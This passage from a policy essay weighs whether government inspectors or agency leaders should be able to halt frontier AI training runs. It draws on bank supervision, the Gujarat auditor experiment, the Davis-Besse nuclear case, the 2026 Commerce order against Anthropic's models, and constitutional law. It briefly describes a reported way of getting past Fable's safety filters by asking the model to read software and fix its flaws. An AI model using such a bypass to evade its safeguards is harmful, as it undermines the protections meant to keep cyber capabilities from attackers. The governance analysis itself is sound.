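This is a regulator's account of its own conduct, and it supports the regulator's request for more power. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more critical, noting that FINMA never used its strongest power. FINMA did face one real difficulty, because Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements even as clients lost confidence in it. A developer could likewise pass every required test while an inspector grew more worried, which is a reason to let someone impose a short hold based on suspicion.

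Bank supervisors also have reason to be cautious about severe orders, because news of one can frighten depositors into the withdrawals it was meant to prevent. An inspector's hold on a training run would not carry that risk, so it offers a middle step between another letter and a drastic intervention.

### How an inspector could misuse the power

The simplest abuse is extortion. An inspector who can cost a developer $20 million could demand money, a job for a relative, or a concession that the law does not require. The inspector might even mean well, and threaten a hold unless the company adopts a safety measure the inspector favours. OCC examiners make informal recommendations to banks whose practices already meet acceptable standards, and GAO criticised the agency for not tracking these recommendations. If the examiner could also halt a training run, an untracked recommendation could become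 an order that the developer had no way to appeal.

The power to halt training makes extortion worse, since an inspector who can only write reports has less to threaten developers with. Giving the power to a Secretary instead would protect developers from a corrupt inspector, but a corrupt Secretary could threaten a 45-day order rather than a three-day hold. In either case, it would help to require that every demand be in writing and open to appeal.

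Personal conviction is harder to police because the inspector may be honest. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten percent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. An inspector who shared that estimate and weighed that risk against the benefits could justify halting almost any frontier run, while one who thought the risk imaginary might never halt any.

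Without stop authority, an inspector with such convictions could only write alarming or complacent reports. Agency leaders have convictions too, but they would at least apply one view to every developer. Making holds expire limits what a zealous inspector can do, especially if the law forbids repeating a hold on the same facts, but there is no comparable safeguard against an inspector who never imposes one.

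The risk of leaks and insider trading comes mainly from inspectors' access to confidential information. An inspector who knows that a new model is disappointing can sell that information even without the power to stop the run. The power to stop runs adds a worse possibility, because an inspector could bet that a company's shares would fall and then order the halt that made them fall. Moving the decision to leaders would make that scheme harder, but more people would know about an order before the developer did, and any of them could trade on it.

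Regulators usually guard against financial conflicts by restricting their employees' investments. Treasury rules generally bar OCC employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning bank shares, though the agency can grant waivers. GAO found that the OCC did not check its records of conflicts when it assigned staff to a bank and relied on employees to disclose them, while the Federal Reserve's scheduling software alerted managers to conflicts automatically. An AI agency would need a similar automatic check and a broader ban on shareholdings that also covered chip makers, cloud companies and rival developers.

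A rival could send an inspector a false tip or promise a job in return for a well-timed halt. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail an inspector, but it would usually value the inspector's access more than the authority to halt a run, since a stolen checkpoint is worth far more than a three-day delay and a suspicious halt would invite an investigation. Requiring a leader's approval for a halt would make sabotage harder, but a second signature would provide much of the same protection, and neither would prevent theft.

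### Rechecking the auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on keeping examiners honest comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where the same researchers studied pollution inspections. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who could win business by being lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants over two years.

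At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, often too little to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the new auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

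Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' audits under each system, so the incentives had changed the auditors' behaviour. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

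The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and rechecks as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each. They expected each part to depend on the others. Random assignment without a fixed fee, for example, would let an auditor charge a plant whatever it would pay to avoid a bad report, which is the extortion problem again. The old system already limited an auditor to three consecutive years at one plant and threatened to disqualify any who cheated, but false reporting was still widespread.

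For AI, the lesson about pay applies most directly to independent verification organizations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the FRONTIER Act and several state proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. It recommends mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money when they judge a developer. Government inspectors already draw a public salary, so a pooled fund would change less for them.

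Rechecks matter for AI inspectors too, but they would work less well than they did in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same smoke. A second AI inspector may find a test result just as ambiguous as the first did. An agency could reliably recheck whether agents reached the internet or a developer skipped a test, but it could not sensibly pay inspectors bonuses for accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows.

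Pooled pay does not in itself reduce inspectors' expertise and may attract more of it, as the higher fee in Gujarat seems to have done. Random assignment loses more expertise, because an AI inspector may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, while a pollution auditor needs about a day at each visit.

### Rotation, waiting periods and second opinions

Rotation limits how long friendships can influence an inspector. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years and team leaders every ten, but GAO found that in 2018 the policy covered only 23.2 percent of the OCC's large-bank staff. There is little evidence that rotation works by itself, and Gujarat's three-year limit is a discouraging example. If an AI inspector needed six months to learn a new company, that would take up a tenth of a five-year posting and a quarter of a two-year one. Because there are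 only a handful of frontier developers, rotation would also send inspectors who know one company's secrets to work inside its rivals.

A cooling-off period blocks the most obvious reward for leniency, a job with the developer. American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave government, from accepting pay from a bank they recently supervised. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar gap between working on a supervisor's team and working for a laboratory. If the ban covered only the developer under inspection, an inspector could still join a rival, and might halt a run beforehand to please that rival. A ban covering all frontier developers would prevent this but discourage more applicants, since a year away from such work is a long time in AI.

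The government could reduce the loss by paying inspectors during the wait. If an agency had 25 inspectors who stayed three years on average, about eight would leave each year. Paying each of them $200,000 for a year would cost about $1.7 million in total, less than a tenth of the cost of one three-day hold on 100,000 chips. The pay would not replace the technical practice they missed.

Pairing inspectors can reduce the risk of capture or the risk of misuse, but it raises the other. Suppose each inspector has an independent 10 percent chance of favouring the developer. If both must sign a halt, the developer can block it by influencing either one, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19 percent. If either can order a halt, the developer must influence both to block it, and the chance that both are compromised is 1 percent. If each inspector also has an independent 10 percent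 chance of abusing the power, requiring both signatures lowers the risk of misuse to 1 percent, while letting either act alone raises it to 19 percent.

A good compromise would require both inspectors to sign a hold based on suspicion, but let either one warn headquarters over the other's objection. Covering five developers around the clock would take about 50 inspectors in pairs, instead of 25 working alone, and an agency short of experts might have to accept weaker ones. The Silicon Valley Bank case also shows how long people can spend seeking agreement.

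Cross-company reviews would make an unusually lenient or strict inspector easier to spot. A team could give the same test to every developer's latest checkpoint in the same month, then ask why one inspector had ignored a result that worried the others. The OCC already uses experts who work across several large banks, but GAO does not measure whether they reduce capture. Visiting specialists would know each run less well than a resident inspector and could miss a mistake that every inspector was making.

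Outside peer review can challenge an outlook that everyone in an agency shares. The OCC's 2013 reviewers prompted it to rewrite its vision statement and recommended moving examiners out of the banks where practicable. The agency began doing so, then reversed course in 2017 because its head considered the move impractical. The OCC resisted GAO's review more, accepting only one of its nine recommendations and rejecting five, including proposals to keep drafts and record conversations with banks. Peer review takes few inspectors away from their work, but reviewers need access to sensitive files and someone must make the agency respond.

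### One small profession

These remedies are harder to apply in AI safety because evaluators and laboratory staff often know one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people capable of supervising a laboratory "have often worked for a laboratory, or will". An inspector may have to judge the work of a former colleague, a close friend or a likely future employer. Even an inspector who never joins a developer may want the approval of people who do, because those people help decide whose research the field respects.

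The same familiarity makes evaluators useful. Leicht predicts that a safety team's chat channel would go quiet if specialists from the National Security Agency joined it. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to both investigate and oversee a laboratory, but warns against depending on any single organisation.

A developer may fear the opposite bias. Many people enter AI safety because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an inspector from this community might be too friendly with a company's safety team and too hostile to its plans for a larger model. Hiring only from within the profession would leave both biases in place. Rotating inspectors would do little to change them, since the next inspector would probably have the same friends and worries.

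If the agency excluded everyone who has worked at an AI laboratory, it would lose too much expertise. The OCC's narrower rule is a better model. It keeps examiners away from any bank that employed them in the previous two years, and away from the whole parent company if it employs their spouse. Under a similar rule, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI could inspect Google but not OpenAI. Shares in a former employer would be a bigger obstacle, because an engineer who still owned part of OpenAI could profit from halting a run at Google. The agency would have to require inspectors to sell these shares, which can be difficult when the company is private.

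Pairing could also bring in an inspector from outside the field. One inspector might know how frontier models work, while the other came from aviation safety, cybersecurity or bank supervision and had no friends at the laboratories. The outsider would understand less of the technical evidence but could ask why an alert that looked alarming had become routine. Only one of the two positions would give up some expertise.

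Agency leaders are more likely to come from outside the profession, which is a good reason to have them confirm a hold. But they would still rely on technical advisers from within the profession. When the evidence is ambiguous, the leader could ask for one opinion from someone who has never worked for a frontier developer or an organisation that evaluates such developers, even if that person needs an extra day to understand the run.

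## Who answers for stopping commercially important work

An outside opinion may improve a leader's decision about a halt, but the leader still has to answer for it. Supporters of leadership control think this accountability is the main reason to give leaders the power to halt training. Some people lose money and time in a halt so that others are safer, and no test can determine how much money the added safety is worth. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to make this kind of judgement by assessing whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. Two engineers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, because one cares more about finding a cure sooner or staying ahead of China.

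The democratic view is that citizens should be able to remove whoever makes such choices for them. Voters cannot remove an inspector, but they can vote out the president who chose the Secretary. The argument is stronger for longer halts, which could change which company or country leads the field.

Critics reply that answering to voters distorts the decision. If a Secretary halts a run, the losses are immediate and the people who bear them can complain to the White House, but nobody sees a disaster that the halt prevented. A politician who expects blame for the losses and no credit for preventing a disaster will tend to wait. The same politician might also halt a run for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the company's criticism of the administration. Elections are a weak check on either fault, since voters judge a president on dozens of issues and a second-term president will not face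 them again.

Regulators have been accused of both faults. In 2001, senior officials let the owner of an Ohio nuclear plant postpone a shutdown that their staff had been ready to order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration, to withdraw two models.

### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

A nuclear reactor's fuel sits in a steel vessel with a removable lid. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the lid was six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it to guide the rods that control the reaction. In early 2001, operators of other plants found cracks that could eventually eject a nozzle from the lid and let the cooling water escape. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked the owners of high-risk plants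 to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting.

The NRC's inspector general (2002) reports in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* that FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to delay the inspection until 30 March 2002, when it planned to refuel. FirstEnergy told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might reduce the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, and would expose the inspection workers to more radiation. But six other plants of the same design had already inspected their nozzles, and all six had found cracks.

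NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. On 16 November, the office director with authority to sign it sent the draft to superiors, with a memo calling it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past the deadline without an inspection. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November.

About six days later, on the director's instructions, a senior manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company and asked what steps might persuade the NRC not to issue the order. The company replied that afternoon that it would shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and keep its backup safety systems available.

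The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff debated the offer for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people chose the order. The second vote was only about whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. That test was much easier on the owner, FirstEnergy, than the one in the draft order, which had rested on the company's failure to show that the plant was safe. The director accepted the offer on 29 November, and the NRC never issued the order.

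When the plant shut down in February, workers found cracks in five nozzles, no worse than the staff had predicted. They also found damage that the NRC had not been looking for, where acid in the leaking water had eaten through the full thickness of the lid in one place. Only a thin steel lining was left to hold back the reactor's coolant, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) described the damage as the most serious safety issue in the American commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC did not let the plant restart until March 2004.

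The inspector general concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy money drove the delay "in large part". Reducing unnecessary burdens on owners was one of the NRC's official goals, and staff acknowledged that they had considered the cost. Many also wanted absolute proof of a violation before acting, although the regulations allowed the agency to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. A senior official added that lawsuits were so burdensome that the agency tried to make sure it would win before it acted. A lawsuit was unlikely here, because the company's president had told the director that the plant would shut down voluntarily if NRC staff remained unconvinced.

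In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners that the finding about money was wrong. He said the staff had agreed to the delay only after concluding that it was safe, and had not known about the corrosion. Meserve has a good point about the corrosion, because it had probably been spreading for several years and enforcing the December deadline would have revealed it only about six weeks earlier.

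Meserve's defence of the process is weaker. The NRC kept no minutes or attendance list for the staff meeting, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy a written safety rationale, a lapse that Meserve conceded in part. GAO found that the agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it borrowed guidance meant for licence changes. GAO also reported that the plant's estimated risk exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted, a claim the NRC (2004) called factually incorrect.

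The Davis-Besse case does not show that an inspector would have done better. The plant had resident inspectors, and according to GAO they knew about acid deposits on the reactor lid and in the air monitors but did not recognise what these meant. The people who wanted to shut the reactor down worked at headquarters. The director who gave way was not a politician, so the case is weak evidence about elections. It is better evidence that any official who has to weigh an owner's costs may accept a later shutdown date.

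The deadline was also hard to defend. Staff had chosen the end of the year because it was practical, and when the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January would be any more dangerous than 31 December, nobody had a good answer. A Secretary who wanted to halt a training run over a slowly growing danger would face the same question. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest pausing runs at checks published in advance, which would avoid the question if an official had to sign any extension and give reasons.

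### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. As Perez explains, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable had filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. American and British government testers had examined Fable before its release.

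At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to identify foreign users, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described only verbally a way to get round Fable's filters, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that this method had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It argued that no developer can yet make such filters perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.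 It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The administration explained itself mainly through the press. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerability. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the warning came from another American company, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively identifies as Amazon.

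Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable remained unavailable. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable was available worldwide again the next day, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method. Perez thinks existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return based on evidence.

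It is harder to tell whether politics influenced the order. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. The think tank CEPA points out that the government and Anthropic were already in litigation over a separate dispute. But Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix, which it would have had less reason to do if it only wanted to punish the company. Officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, so Anthropic was not their only concern.

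Published reasons would have made the motive easier to judge. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Congress questioned an official about the order only after the controls had ended. The administration has since drawn up a framework for releasing new models but had not published it by October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

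Lawyers have mostly doubted the order's legal basis. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both require an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet hardly counts as one, because the user receives the model's answers but never sees its parameters. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software from controls on sharing with foreigners inside the United States, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct its source code.

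Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The firm also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against all foreigners. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) took a more favourable early view, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

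An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the Commerce Department's export controls on 23 June. Export-control law exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge an agency, so a challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed, which probably left the court little to decide.

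The order applied to finished models, and Commerce used a law that Congress had written for other purposes, so it is a poor guide to how a Secretary would behave under a statute that required written findings. But it shows that a willing senior official can act within days, and that seniority alone does not lead an official to explain the decision.

### What the Constitution allows

A statute would also have to satisfy the Constitution, whose requirements differ among the three designs. Under the Appointments Clause, the president must appoint the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint lesser ones. Ordinary employees need no such appointment. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were officers because they held continuing posts created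 by law and exercised significant authority. Because staff had selected the judge in his case, Lucia won a new hearing before a different judge.

An inspector with a permanent post and discretion to halt a training run might well be an officer too. Congress could solve this by having the Secretary appoint each inspector personally. If the agency skipped this step, a developer could ask a court to throw out the halt. An inspector who only investigated and made recommendations would probably be an ordinary employee.

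*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) sets a tighter limit. The Secretary of Commerce had properly appointed the patent judges in that case, but no superior in the executive branch could overturn their rulings. The Court held that only an officer confirmed by the Senate could have such final say, and it let the director of the Patent Office review the rulings. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court upheld the appointment of a panel that decides which preventive care insurers must cover, because the Secretary of Health could dismiss the members and block their recommendations.

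An inspector can therefore probably order a halt if an agency head can end it. A law that let the halt continue over the Secretary's objection would be at serious risk of being struck down. The rulings also weaken the democratic argument against inspectors, since the Court accepted a chain of command in which a senior official could reverse the decision but did not have to make it first. The Appointments Clause does not bind the states, so California could give its evaluators more independence.

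Agency leaders may have little protection from the president. *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) established that the president can dismiss the single head of an agency at will. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, gave members of some multi-member commissions more security. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, and that December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a direct challenge to the precedent. Anyone designing an AI agency should assume that a president could dismiss its leaders for halting a run or for refusing to halt one. That power would make the leaders more answerable to voters but also easier to pressure.

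The Constitution also guarantees due process, which normally means a hearing before the government takes away property or stops someone using it. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the main precedent for acting before a hearing. A 1977 law required federal inspectors to order work at a surface mine to stop immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. Mine operators argued that they should have a hearing first and pointed to mistaken orders. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that emergencies justify swift action, that the statute defined the danger specifically enough to guide inspectors, and that operators could get prompt review afterwards. It said the mistakes did not make the procedure unconstitutional, because some are inevitable in any system of regulation.

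The surface-mining law in *Hodel* resembled an inspector's hold. The Secretary of the Interior had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and an order to stop mining lapsed after thirty days unless there was a public hearing at or near the mine. *Hodel* is thus good authority for letting an AI inspector act before a hearing when a listed event occurs. It gives less support to a halt based on general suspicion, because the inspector would have less legal guidance. For fines, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave defendants a right to a jury when the SEC seeks penalties for fraud, so an agency that could halt a run by itself might still need a court to fine a developer for ignoring the order.

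Private evaluators face the strictest limit. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred it from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court found the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not put it out of business without that review. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept the power to decide.

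Congress could therefore safely let an IVO find a danger and recommend a halt. If Congress let the IVO order a halt, it would be wise to require an official's approval first, especially for a long halt whose harm a later review could not undo. A three-day hold would do far less harm than expulsion, so a court might accept it without prior approval, but the question is open. A government inspector would have a clearer right to act at once. A supervisor under the kind of contract Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would avoid the problem if the developer had agreed freely, but perhaps not if the government had required the contract.

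### Reasons, reports and discipline

The table sets out what each design can offer, drawing on the proposals and the laws they resemble.

| Safeguard | Inspector decides | Agency leaders decide | Inspector's hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A short notice that identifies the danger | Full findings, prepared with staff and lawyers | A short notice, then full findings if leaders confirm |
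| Publication | The notice, with secrets removed | A public summary, if the statute requires one | The notice and an independent review |
| Reports to the legislature | The agency reports on its inspectors' halts | The Secretary reports each order | The agency reports confirmed, lifted and lapsed holds |
| Appeal | To a tribunal and the agency head, after the halt | To the department, then a court | To agency leaders within days, then a court |
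| Discipline | The agency can retrain, move or dismiss the inspector | The president can dismiss the leader, and Congress can hold hearings | Both, each for their own decision |

Disciplining inspectors works better than the democratic argument implies. An agency can dismiss an inspector over a single bad halt, but hardly anyone will change their vote for president because of one training run. Voters can judge a general policy, such as how much risk the country should accept, better than they can judge a particular order. This suggests that elected officials and their appointees should write the list of triggers and decide on long halts, while inspectors answer to the agency for how they apply the list.

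A legislature can judge favouritism only if it can compare cases. If a Secretary halted a critic's run but let a friend's continue on the same evidence, a report listing only the halts would conceal the difference. Congress would also need to see decisions not to halt, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly require those to be reported. Publishing everything would be unwise, since a full account of how to bypass Fable's filters might have helped attackers. The agency could publish the date, the trigger, the official's name and the expiry date, and send the technical evidence to a few congressional committees. Lutnick could have done this in June with little difficulty.

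The record should also include internal disagreement. The NRC had a formal process for staff who disagreed with a decision, but the three people who first voted to shut down Davis-Besse told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to use it. An AI agency could record every adviser's view automatically, so that nobody would have to volunteer as a dissenter.

The inspector's hold has a modest advantage here, because the inspector writes down the evidence before any politician becomes involved. A leader who lifts the hold then has to act against that written record. An agency could get much the same benefit without letting inspectors stop work, by keeping their written recommendations and sending them to Congress. But a document alone may not be enough. At Davis-Besse, the draft order set out the case for a shutdown, and the director still set it aside without recording why. A statute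 could prevent this by allowing a hold to be lifted early only after the leader has signed the reasons for doing so.
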